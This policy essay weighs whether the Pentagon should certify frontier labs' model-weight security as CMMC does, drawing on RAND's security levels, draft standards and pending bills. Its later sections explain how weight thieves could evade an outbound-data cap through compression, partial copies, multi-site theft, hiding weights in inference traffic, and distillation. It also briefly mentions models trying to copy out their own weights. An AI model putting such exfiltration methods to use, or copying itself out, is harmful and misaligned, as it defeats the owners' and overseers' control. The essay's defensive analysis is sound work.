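Neither piece is about model weights. A machine shop that holds the Navy's drawings loses little of its own if someone copies them, but a frontier lab's weights are among its most valuable possessions, so the lab has a strong reason to guard them without prompting from the Pentagon. Supporters can accept this and still want the check. A lab whose model is stolen loses sales and a lead over its competitors, but it doesn't bear the harm of a hostile state having the model, which is what concerns the Pentagon. Left to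 itself, a lab will decide how much security to buy based on its own losses.

Inspecting security before a theft also suits model weights better than imposing a False Claims Act penalty afterwards, because nobody can take back a stolen model. This is the supporters' best argument, but it depends on whether an inspection would find the weaknesses that a capable attacker would use.

Arrington has also made a weaker argument. In June 2025, as the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, she told contractors to stop complaining that CMMC was too hard. "What you're saying is you're noncompliant," she said, according to MeriTalk. Breaking Defense's *‘Stop doing that’* (2025) reports that she added that she did not want China, Russia and others to know more than they already did. But a company can meet every requirement and still object to the cost of proving it. Her tone would also work badly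 on frontier labs, which have plenty of other customers.

The last argument is that the requirements would spread. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for section 1513, says the provision closes "a dangerous gap" in the protection of military AI. It expects the purchasing rules to give vendors a commercial reason to design security in from the start, and names model theft among the threats. Crowell & Moring's lawyers, who have less of a stake in the provision, also think the Pentagon's buying power could help set de facto standards outside national security. Freshfields adds that companies that invested early in meeting the existing defence rules gained a competitive edge.

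This could happen in two ways. If a lab sells the Pentagon the same model it sells everyone else, better protection for that model's weights benefits all its customers. And once a certificate exists, a bank or an allied government can ask for it without writing its own standard. The planned government-wide rules on CUI are some evidence for this, though they would spread the requirements but not the outside assessment. A frontier lab also depends less on the Pentagon than a missile manufacturer does, so the Pentagon may have less influence as a customer than the size of the defence budget suggests.

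### Where implementation stands

Almost a year after the law passed, there is no public sign of a framework, a draft of one or a proposed DFARS amendment. There is also no public sign that the Pentagon gave the defence committees the June update the law required, but the law did not require publication, so the committees may have it.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) reviewed the provision in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, a few weeks after the update fell due. They read section 1513 as giving at least as much weight to the risks of AI systems as to the drawbacks of slowing them down, and they doubt that the Pentagon weighs them the same way. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's strategy memo of 9 January 2026 includes the line "speed wins" and states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold do not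 argue for certification as such, but they conclude that Congress may have to be "dogged" in ensuring that the cost-benefit analysis is rigorous.

Their worry looks justified. A presidential memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon 120 days to revise its purchasing processes so that it could bring in the most advanced models quickly, but the order to write the security framework had no deadline.

Section 1513 also requires the Pentagon to seek collaboration with industry and academia, and Basumallik and colleagues urged experts to watch for a request for information. The Pentagon did issue a request that summer, but it was about CMMC itself. Davies, discussing the responses in September, said that advanced AI threats made cybersecurity especially important, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Those threats are a reason to want the AI framework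 soon, but the CMMC review makes it harder to write, because officials who must extend CMMC "to the maximum extent feasible" do not yet know what its next version will be.

The defence authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 seems unlikely to help. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October 2026 (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), but the bill was not yet law at the start of December. The Senate Armed Services Committee lists security standards for AI agents and grants to help small businesses and non-traditional contractors pay for CMMC Level 2 certification, but no change to section 1513. The grants would ease the cost of outside assessment while still requiring it.

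The House subcommittee's text from May, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying new models rapidly. Its Sec. 1513 is easy to mistake for an amendment but deals with autonomous weapons policy. Negotiators could still add a deadline. They could also copy the briefing requirement in the 2026 law's section on assessing AI models, under which the Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of each major milestone. Basumallik and colleagues recommend that Congress consider this requirement for other AI provisions.

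The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would add a clause to the Pentagon's AI contracts requiring developers of frontier models to report the theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the bill on 2 June, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. Developers would also have to report credible evidence of attempted theft and cases in which a model tries to copy out its own weights. The Pentagon would have seven days to notify Congress, and 90 days from enactment to add the clause to existing contracts. The present 72-hour rule in the DFARS does not ordinarily cover a lab's commercial weights. The bill would cover them without any assessors, so it could take effect much sooner than a certification scheme, but the Pentagon would learn of most thefts only after they had happened.

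## The case against copying CMMC, and what its critics would do instead

Most of CMMC's critics are thinking of machine shops, universities or software vendors, and some of their arguments apply to frontier labs much better than others. Some critics want to bind contractors to real security requirements but think certificates are a poor way to do it. Others oppose any binding rule for AI because they see slowness as the greater danger and trust the labs to protect their weights by working with the security agencies.

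### Binding security without certificates

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, suspended outside assessments in July 2026 but kept the 110 requirements of SP 800-171 in force. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she told a conference in September, according to DefenseScoop.

Contractors who answered the Pentagon's request for comments went further. A small manufacturer wrote that a company has already done the useful work before the assessor arrives, so the assessment "primarily produces a certificate of compliance". It would rather have spent the money on training, monitoring and backups. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell commercial products to the government, included the comment anonymously in its submission, *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026). Universities made a similar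 complaint. Cummings reports that managing and documenting compliance often costs more than the security measures themselves, and that universities could put some of that money into reducing risk.

These witnesses would all save money if the requirement went away, but the accreditation body would not, so its evidence is more damaging. The Cyber AB (2026) had to pass a government assessment against the same 110 requirements, and told the task force that it had run some exercises "solely to satisfy assessment expectations". For example, it wrote risk assessments to match the wording of the controls and the keywords assessors look for. If the organisation that oversees the assessors prepares this way, a frontier lab's compliance department probably would too.

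The critics also doubt that a certificate means the same thing from one company to the next. Another coalition member wrote that consultants and assessors can reach different conclusions about the same network. Two certified companies may therefore have unequal protection, and contractors spend money guarding against an assessor's preferences when they could be fixing known weaknesses. I expect this problem to be worse for model weights at first, because assessors have years of practice with SP 800-171 and none with a model-weight standard, which the Pentagon has yet to write.

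A less familiar problem with the one-off inspections Davies criticises is that a company must pay for another complete assessment if it makes a significant change to a certified system, even if its three-year certification has not expired. The Cyber AB calls this an "acute disincentive" to modernise or to add security. A machine shop may be able to leave its network alone for three years, but a frontier lab keeps adding data centres and rewriting its internal software. Under the same rule, it would have to hold back changes, including security improvements, or buy one assessment after another. This seems to me the most serious objection to copying CMMC for model weights.

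The Pentagon was persuaded by a different objection, that certification drives suppliers away. Davies's suspension memo described "significant and often prohibitive burdens", especially for small businesses and companies new to defence work (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*, 2026). Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition, blamed cybersecurity rules for "locking out the very startups" and small manufacturers behind American innovation (Department of War, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026). Callye Keen, who runs a small defence manufacturer in Virginia, told reporters that every year he has to choose between a new machine, a robot, another engineer and compliance (DefenseScoop).

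Keen's choice is real, but no frontier lab faces it. The argument applies better to the smaller companies around the labs, since section 1513 also reaches firms that only host or deploy covered AI. Copying CMMC for all of them could repeat the damage that small manufacturers describe, unless the Pentagon used the proportionality clause to require less of them.

A large lab could still decide that the Pentagon's business is not worth the intrusion. CMMC's critics seldom make this argument, because few of their members could afford to give up that business.

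Finally, certification is slow to take effect, and AI changes much faster than the systems CMMC was built for. The Pentagon announced CMMC in 2019, and seven years later it has no date for making outside assessment a general condition of its contracts. Basumallik and colleagues see the same problem in a neighbouring part of the 2026 defence law, which gives the Pentagon until January 2028 to assess the major AI systems it uses, although companies release new frontier models many times a year.

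The mismatch matters less for weight security than for testing models, because an assessor of weight security would examine the lab's buildings, staff and computers, most of which would still be there when the next model arrived. A detailed list of controls would go out of date quickly, though, as the programme's standard already has. CMMC still uses Revision 2 of SP 800-171, while the proposed rules for civilian agencies use Revision 3, and the coalition complains that its members may have to meet both.

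### Government teams, monitoring and direct law

Critics who still want binding security have several alternatives, and they could be combined.

**Government assessors.** Davies says the Pentagon's contracts already let it assess a contractor at any time, in person or by examining documents. The Cyber AB replies that the Pentagon could never build an inspectorate large enough for the whole defence industry. That is probably true, but there are far fewer frontier labs to assess. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*): SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Not all of them train frontier models.

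A government team could inspect that many companies every year. It could include people who know how foreign intelligence services operate, and it could draw on classified reports that private assessors do not ordinarily see. This would resemble CMMC Level 3, which DIBCAC already assesses, but without the private assessment that has to come first. The weakness is that these inspections would happen only when officials chose to conduct them. To make a lab's eligibility for contracts depend on an inspection, the Pentagon would have to write that requirement into a rule, which would create something very like a certificate.

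The Cyber AB has proposed a version of the continuous checking that Davies wants, which is some evidence that the two sides are closer than they appear in the argument over the suspension. Under its proposal, assessors could examine only what had changed since the last assessment, and requirements would be lighter for companies that continuously monitor their own systems with automated checks of settings and known vulnerabilities. The Cyber AB thinks the Pentagon would have to amend Part 170 to allow this.

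Monitoring suits weights fairly well. A lab can log every attempt to read the file and every large transfer out of its network, and an assessor could then ask for the records of any week in the year. But monitoring software will not detect that a foreign intelligence service has recruited an engineer with access to the weights, at least until the engineer does something unusual. Someone outside the lab must also see the records, because otherwise the lab is still assessing itself.

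Until the review produces something better, the Pentagon will treat a much simpler top-ten list called "Brilliant at the Basics" as a practical benchmark for contractors, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). Such a list makes sense for a company with 20 employees, but it would do little against the state attackers that RAND's upper levels address, who can be expected to get past basic defenses.

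**Credit for other audits.** Independent assessors already check one of the coalition's members against two NIST standards every year, but it has to start again for CMMC. The Cyber AB would also give credit for accredited certificates such as ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. A lab that holds such certificates would avoid some duplicate work, but the certificates would not show that it could stop an attack by a state, because they weren't designed to.

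A law directly regulating frontier developers would bind a lab whether or not it sold anything to the Pentagon, which no contract clause can do. California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI. Basumallik and colleagues describe them as transparency and reporting requirements, and compare them with federal provisions that leave the substantive thresholds to others. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights, but it lets each developer choose the level of protection.

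Critics who favour a law over a contract clause have a good argument about which companies the rule would reach, but they have no easy way to avoid relying on assessors. Congress could set a minimum level of weight security and give an agency the power to inspect. Nobody has yet found the votes for that, and the agency would have the same difficulties with evidence and changing systems that the Pentagon has.

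### What defenders of outside assessment reply

The Cyber AB defends private assessment by ruling out the alternatives. The Pentagon can't stop buying from industry, so it can trust companies to assess themselves, inspect them itself or have accredited private firms do it. The Cyber AB says the Pentagon has tried self-assessment and has evidence that it failed, even with the False Claims Act as a deterrent. It also says Pentagon inspections would not scale. That leaves private assessors, whom the Cyber AB oversees, so it could be expected to favor them.

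The argument is sound for the defence industry as a whole, but much weaker for a handful of labs, which the government could inspect itself. It still shows that the critics need to replace the outside assessor with some other outsider.

The Cyber AB also cites its own experience, admitting that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment it later paid for and the government's assessment. It blames a conflict of interest that any company would have, since the staff who report security gaps are often the ones whose job was to prevent them. A frontier lab would have the same conflict, however good its security team.

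George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) gives a more detached reply to the charge that CMMC is paperwork. It agrees that a company can have a security plan and weak access controls, or record a dangerous gap and do nothing about it. But it adds that a self-assessment score can be just as empty, and that self-assessment "is not the same" as independent assurance, which matters when the government needs confidence in what a contractor has done. If documents can mislead, the natural remedy is an assessor who tests the controls. The Cyber AB has asked for something similar, with affordable penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission, and live rehearsals of incidents and recovery.

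CMMC's defenders argue that suppliers can meet its requirements and that the government could help them pay. About 2,000 contractors have earned Level 2 certificates since early 2025, and the Cyber AB points out that roughly 80% of the assessors are themselves small businesses that met the same 110 requirements. Both figures cover only companies that succeeded, so they are weak evidence about those that gave up. Arrington, who built CMMC, proposes government-backed loans for cybersecurity, since most lenders do not know how to judge such a loan.

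Removing the assessor also leaves companies more exposed under the False Claims Act, which covers "reckless disregard" for the truth as well as deliberate lies, as Fuentes and colleagues explain. One recent settlement over inflated scores was for $4.6 million. The universities anticipated this risk and asked the Pentagon for a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability, for organisations that follow published guidance and document reasonable diligence. But qualifying would require much of the paperwork that the universities wanted to avoid.

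### The case for leaving weights to the labs

Opponents of any mandate begin with the need for speed, as Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memo does. Applied to security, the reasoning is that slow approval is sure to do harm, because troops go without the best model while they wait, whereas a theft may never happen.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June adds a second argument. Besides rejecting a licensing regime, it aims to speed up the use of AI in cyber defence, according to the Washington Examiner article. If better models help defenders find and repair weaknesses, then rules that delay those models also weaken security. This is a serious objection to mandates, although it applies much more to rules on building or releasing models than to rules on protecting their weights.

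Three days later Trump signed the national security memorandum that ordered faster purchasing of AI. Basumallik and colleagues report that it calls for models "from multiple vendors". A strict security condition could work against that aim if it left only one or two labs eligible. The Pentagon has already lost one supplier, Anthropic, which its May agreements excluded in a dispute over contract terms.

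The administration considers security important but expects to achieve it through cooperation rather than a mandate. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*, reports that Trump directed the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies. DeCesare (2026), in *What Trump's Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean*, describes the executive order and the national security memorandum as promoting innovation and strengthening cybersecurity while avoiding what the White House calls "burdensome regulation".

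There is a good practical argument for cooperation without certification. Government agencies know most about how foreign intelligence services steal things, and the labs know their own systems, so each needs the other's information. A lab will share more if admitting a weakness cannot lose it a contract or be used as evidence in a False Claims Act case. Under a certification scheme, its lawyers would advise it to tell the government as little as the rules allowed, so the Pentagon would have a certificate but know less about the lab's actual problems.

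### What the labs have promised

Voluntary protection depends partly on frameworks that the labs publish and can revise. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic promised stronger security once a model became dangerous enough. This security was meant to make theft of the weights unlikely by criminals and other non-state attackers, and possible for a state only at significant expense. In May 2025, days before it first applied this standard to a model, Anthropic narrowed it to exclude insiders who already had access to the systems that process weights. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy again and dropped its pledge to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate.

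OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, calls for stricter security controls when a model reaches a capability threshold the company labels "High". It also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, is tied more closely to an outside scale. Its February 2025 version recommends security in line with RAND's levels, rising to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Google DeepMind said the value of these measures depended on other developers adopting them too.

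Voluntary security is weak partly because each lab's commitment depends on what its competitors do, but the labs have a fair point. Strong protection slows research and costs money, so a lab that pays for it alone falls behind its rivals. The public also gains little from one lab's security if a thief can steal a similar model from another. Each company therefore has a reason to include an exit clause in its commitments, and OpenAI's framework has one.

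### Whether cooperation is enough

Supporters of a mandate reply that a common rule would remove this problem, because every lab selling to the Pentagon would carry the same burden. They can also answer the argument about speed by arguing that a lead over a rival is worth having only while the rival cannot copy the model. On this view, the need for speed is a reason to avoid slow paperwork but a poor reason to leave the weights badly guarded.

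They also object that outsiders cannot judge secret arrangements. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing a lab's defences would help attackers, but Congress would find it hard to tell whether a secret arrangement was strong or weak. Tucker also reports that the companies were offering ideas in order to keep their federal contracts, so they may be cooperating partly because of the government's buying power, which opponents of a mandate would rather not use.

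In Section 1513, Congress already required the Pentagon to make contractors implement its security framework. A strategy memo or an executive order cannot repeal that statute, but the administration can influence how strict the framework is and how soon it appears.

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in October 2026, combines ideas from both sides. It would give the Pentagon 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, Vincent reports. The companies would have to disclose their security practices and who has access to their model weights. They would have to report thefts of weights within 72 hours of discovery, and serious vulnerabilities within seven days of finding that they were material. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information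 was still accurate, whereas CMMC requires an affirmation once a year.

The security guidance itself would be voluntary, though neither sponsor argues for leaving the labs alone. Gillibrand says the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", and Banks wants it to have the visibility to stop insider threats. Under their bill, the Pentagon would learn far more about weights than it could through CMMC, and a lab could change its defences without buying a new assessment. But the Pentagon would rely on the companies' own reports, and a lab could truthfully report that its weights were poorly protected without breaking the rule.

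## Can weight security be written as requirements an assessor can check?

A CMMC assessor checks short statements about a company, without having to decide whether the company is secure. NIST has broken the 110 requirements of SP 800-171 into 320 of these statements, called assessment objectives, each of which is either true of the company or not. For example, the requirement to limit access to authorised users becomes six objectives, including that the company has identified its authorised users and that it keeps everyone else out. NIST also lists documents to examine, people to interview and mechanisms to test.

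To certify weight security the way CMMC certifies contractors, the Pentagon would need a list of requirements for weights that an assessor can check, and no government body has published one. RAND's 2024 report comes closest, with concrete measures for each of its five security levels, but RAND describes them as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expects security teams to adapt them.

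### The attacker and the measures at each of RAND's levels

RAND describes the attacker at each level by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL4 must also have everything in SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Attacker assumed | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with some professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Access control, access logs, multifactor authentication, encryption where practical |
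| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, physical security keys, logs nobody can edit, an outside penetration test |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | A few central copies, no direct reading of the file, approval by several people, an insider threat programme, an elite red team |
| SL4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources | Isolated storage, a hardware limit on outbound data, protection of weights in use, audited hardware |
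| SL5 | 1,000 specialists with knowledge years ahead of the public, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network or special tamperproof devices, armed guards, protection equal to that for top secret intelligence |

A lab meets much of SL1 by using a reputable cloud provider and modern office software, and RAND considers SL1 adequate only against the most trivial attackers. SL2 is ordinary good security done thoroughly, with deadlines for installing updates and no forgotten copies of the weights. Some labs may not meet even SL2. In her talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which SL2 forbids.

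Because SL3 covers insiders, it changes how a lab's own staff work. No employee may read the weight file directly, however senior. RAND offers three ways to let people use the weights anyway:

- They can work through a reviewed interface that returns only the model's output.
- They can run any code they like in an environment whose total output is limited, for example to less than 1% of the size of the weights in a year.
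- They can work freely on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

RAND suggests letting at most 100 people use the second method and 50 the third, with only 20 able to copy the weights. It notes that much existing software for debugging and for studying how models work gives full access to the weights, so adopting SL3 would require some researchers to change their habits.

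RAND's SL3 benchmark lists SP 800-171 and CMMC Level 3 among many other requirements. A lab that fully met Level 3 would therefore meet only part of a benchmark meant to defend against criminals and insiders, although the Pentagon designed Level 3 with well-resourced, persistent attackers in mind. RAND wrote before the Pentagon had finished the Level 3 rules, and expected them to be useful against "persistent nonstate actors".

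From SL4 up, a lab may no longer trust software at the most important points. A physical device limits the total data leaving the protected servers each year to perhaps 5% of the size of the weights. The weights stay encrypted except inside a sealed part of the processor, a technique called confidential computing. Changes to the code that handles weights wait at least 24 hours so that several people can object. The security team has about 100 members, at least ten of whom have dealt with state hacking groups first hand.

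At SL5, a lab can keep the weights on a network with no outside connection, from which no more than 50 gigabytes of data may leave in a month by any means. Alternatively, it can keep them in a tamperproof device that can run and adjust the model but cannot output the weights. Nobody may work on the system alone, and the lab must maintain eight independent layers of defence, each meant to hold even if the other seven fail.

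### What RAND said could not yet be done

In 2024 RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that a lab would probably need help from the national security agencies. It did not believe that off-the-shelf products could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It knew of no working example of the tamperproof device. Confidential computing for AI chips existed but was not ready for production, and the available versions did not protect against someone with physical access to the chip.

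The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about details at SL3 and about the basis of the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Some said weights could not be secure unless access was cut to the low tens of people, which others found unnecessary or unworkable.

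Experts disagree about what the requirements achieve at the levels designed for state attackers. That is awkward for a certification scheme, because when the Pentagon makes a company pay to meet a requirement, it should be able to say what the requirement achieves.

RAND's measures also vary in how easy they are to check. An assessor could count the people able to copy the weights or time the delay on a code change. It is much harder to verify that the security team has "unreasonable" power to overrule product managers, or that a lab has invested significantly in advanced systems. In a few places RAND is more precise than CMMC. SP 800-171 requires companies to correct software flaws "in a timely manner", and the assessor checks each company against a deadline the company chose. At SL3, RAND would require critical security updates to be installed within seven days on production systems and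 two days on staff devices.

### What carries over from CMMC

The table compares RAND's measures with the wording of the 110 requirements and the 24 additions at Level 3.

| RAND's measure | In the 110 requirements | Added at Level 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access only for those who need it (SL1) | Authorised users, least privilege | Only devices the company controls | Carries over |
| Logs of access to weights (SL1, SL2) | Logging, review, protection of logs | Round-the-clock security operations centre | Carries over |
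| Strong authentication (SL1, SL2) | Multifactor authentication | Systems authenticate each other | Carries over, but RAND specifies physical keys |
| Encryption in storage and transit (SL2) | Both | Nothing further | Carries over |
| Isolated storage (SL4) | Control of network boundaries | Physical or logical isolation | Partly covered |
| Red team with access to designs and code (SL3) | Periodic review of the company's own controls | Yearly penetration test | Partly covered |
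| Insider programme, approval by several people (SL3) | Screening before access, awareness training, separation of duties | Protection when adverse information about a person emerges | Mostly missing |
| Audited hardware, vetted suppliers (SL4, SL5) | Nothing specific | Supply-chain risk assessment and plan | Mostly missing |
| Limits on the volume of data leaving (SL3, SL4) | Control of where information flows, but no limit on volume | Secure transfer between systems | Missing |
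| Interfaces that never expose the file (SL3) | Nothing | Nothing | Missing |
| Protection of weights in use (SL4) | Nothing | Nothing | Missing |

The three measures are missing because NIST wrote SP 800-171 for documents that people have to open and read. An engineer with permission to see a drawing can usually copy it, and the requirements mostly keep out people without that permission. But a lab can let hundreds of staff use a model without giving any of them the weights file. This difference is probably the defender's biggest advantage, and no CMMC requirement is based on it.

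The Pentagon could fill some of the other gaps with requirements from SP 800-172, the source of the Level 3 additions. The 11 requirements it left out of Level 3 include dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve a critical operation, and enhanced staff screening that continues after hiring. NIST has already written assessment objectives for both, so adding them for weights would be fairly easy. The Pentagon would have to find the three missing measures elsewhere or write them itself.

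### The standards that have followed

The most detailed attempt so far to write weight security as requirements is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published as version 0.1 in March. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, which is housed in a nonprofit and brings together lab staff, data centre operators, chip suppliers and security specialists, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though this does not commit either person to the contents. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft therefore covers only what a lab must start years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

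It is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of controls for government systems, from which NIST also derived the 110 requirements. Many of the controls contain blanks, such as how often to run a test. An overlay fills in the blanks for a particular purpose and adds guidance. This format suits the Pentagon well because section 1513 directs it to draw on NIST's SP 800 series, and NIST has published assessment procedures for the underlying controls.

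Under the draft, a lab would develop its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. Systems on that network that handle the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", each in a single building and running only code that the lab has tested and signed. Hardware would limit the data leaving an enclave, and larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media.

An assessor could easily check some of these requirements. For example, at least two encryption devices from different suppliers must protect every link between facilities, and every entrance to a protected area must have interlocking doors. The physical security requirements borrow the intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold their most sensitive material, under which guards must respond to an alarm within five or 15 minutes. Those agencies have inspected buildings against such rules for decades,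 so inspectors can already use the physical requirements.

The control on copying data out is less finished. It requires an organisation to prevent data theft and to run exfiltration tests (attempts to smuggle data out) at a frequency it sets. Thiergart and colleagues add that a lab must physically limit outbound traffic, but they let the lab set both the limit and the frequency of testing. They also let the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit its protected facilities. These choices are sensible in a draft for labs that want to protect themselves, but in a contract they would let the lab set its own standard and certify that it had met it.

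The draft also shows that much of RAND's 2024 list of obstacles remains. Memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depends on the host computer's processor, and commercial suppliers still exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. The draft leaves open whether private vetting of staff can ever be good enough without the government's help, and whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state. If such links can't be secured, a lab may be unable to train one model across several distant sites. An assessor cannot pass a company on a requirement that no supplier can yet meet, so the Pentagon would have to phase in some of these requirements. Nevo has proposed a national sprint to develop what is missing.

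NIST is writing its own overlays on SP 800-53 for AI, in a project called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. It renamed the project in October 2026 after an executive order told agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The project covers five proposed uses, and model weights are among the components it is meant to address. The most relevant of the five is a set of controls for AI developers.

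In late October 2026 the developer overlay was still only a proposal. NIST had aimed to publish a first draft for comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. Instead, in January 2026 it released an annotated outline, which was for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies, rather than for the developers of frontier models. In the outline, NIST (2026) assumes that an organisation already has the catalogue's "moderate" set of controls in place. A lab that met CMMC Level 2 would already have many of those controls, since the 110 requirements come from the same set. NIST's overlays are voluntary, but the Pentagon could make one binding by citing it in a contract clause, as it did with SP 800-171.

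U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the National Security Agency to develop guidance that identifies vulnerabilities in advanced AI, the parts of the supply chain and development process that would most help an adversary, and strategies for detecting and recovering from attacks. The section does not name model weights or set a deadline, and working with the agency is voluntary. The agency's director may publish the guidance in classified or unclassified form.

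There is no public sign of the guidance yet, though a classified version could exist. In October the agency's AI centre joined NIST and others in advising organisations on how to prepare for AI-related incidents (NSA, 2026). DiMolfetta reports that President Trump's June memorandum directed agencies to guard frontier models and the data centres behind them. A separate bill would have the NSA recommend protections specifically for weights, according to ExecutiveGov.

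The NSA probably knows more than anyone about the attackers at the top of RAND's scale, which makes its guidance the most valuable of the three. It would also be the hardest to certify against, because a private assessor without a clearance could not work from a classified document, and a lab could not show its other customers which requirements it had met.

### A copying limit as an assessment objective

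A limit on outbound data is the best test of whether weight security can take CMMC's form, because such a limit relies on the weights being a very large file. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the lab caps traffic leaving the servers that hold them at 20 gigabytes a day. A thief who used the whole allowance would need 100 days to copy them. The cap averages about 1.9 megabits per second, slower than most home broadband.

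In the style of NIST's objectives, the requirement could read: limit the total data leaving all systems that hold the weights to 20 gigabytes in any 24 hours. The assessor would then determine whether:

- the lab has identified every system that stores or can decrypt the weights, and every connection out of those systems, including backup and maintenance links;
- a hardware device enforces the limit on the total across all those connections;
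- no single person can change or bypass the limit;
- the lab records the daily total and investigates when it comes close to the limit;
- a transfer that would exceed the limit fails.

The assessor would examine the network diagram, the device's settings, the record of every change to them, and traffic logs for weeks of the assessor's choosing. Interviews with the engineers who maintain the connections might reveal one that is missing from the diagram. To test the device, the assessor would send 25 gigabytes of random data from a weight server to an outside address and check whether the device stops the transfer at 20. These checks are at least as specific as what assessors already do, and the test leaves little room for differing interpretations.

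A lab could pass and still be badly protected because, as RAND points out, a thief need not take the whole file. Labs often store each weight as a 16-bit number, but models still perform decently at four bits, which would cut 2 terabytes to 500 gigabytes and the 100 days to 25. Many large models also consist of partly separate "experts", and a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous, which would cut the time to just over six days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) addresses stronger compression, which would shorten the time again. RAND advises assuming that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the file. On that rule, a cap meant to make stealing this model take 100 days should be 2 gigabytes a day.

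RAND's limits are much tighter than 20 gigabytes a day, which adds up to more than three and a half complete copies of the weights in a year. Its example limit for SL4, 5% a year, would allow this lab 100 gigabytes, which the lab would reach in five days at the cap. An assessor who checks only that the device enforces the lab's chosen number would miss this difference, so the Pentagon would have to set the number, or a formula for it, in the requirement.

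A strict numerical cap is hard to reconcile with selling access to a model. A service that reached 100 million people in a day through servers under this cap could send each of them about 200 bytes, or some 30 words. A lab would spread its customers over many sites, each with a copy of the weights, and might ask for a separate cap at each. A thief inside ten sites could then take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in ten days. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they would fail and severely harm legitimate use.

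A thief can also hide stolen weights in a popular service's normal traffic. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumes an attacker who has taken over a server, opens fake customer accounts and sends the weights out inside what look like the model's answers. The volume never exceeds the cap, so the device doesn't stop it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) addresses the same weakness, and notes that users legitimately make enormous numbers of calls to a model every day. A model's normal output is predictable, so software can check whether the model would plausibly have given a particular answer. An assessor would need a second objective for that check, and it would be considerably harder to write.

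Other routes avoid the cap. Someone could carry out a disk, or find a copy on a machine that the lab forgot to list. A rival can also imitate a model without touching its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), Chinese developers have taken billions of tokens from American models this way. A billion tokens of text is only about 4 gigabytes. The cap also doesn't protect the know-how behind a model, and RAND lists 44 methods of attacking that.

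Even where the cap works, it only delays intruders. RAND notes that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years, so a 100-day delay helps only if the lab is good at detecting intruders within that time. The objective about investigating high traffic is therefore as important as the hardware.

### Whether only an attack can show that the defences work

A sceptic can accept every objective above and still say that checking them misses the point, because state attackers look for whatever the list left out. RAND gives this view considerable support. It assumes that capable states have methods unknown to the experts it consulted, and it warns that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. It also mentions several American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered serious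 breaches. On this view, the only informative assessment is to hire skilled people to try to steal the weights.

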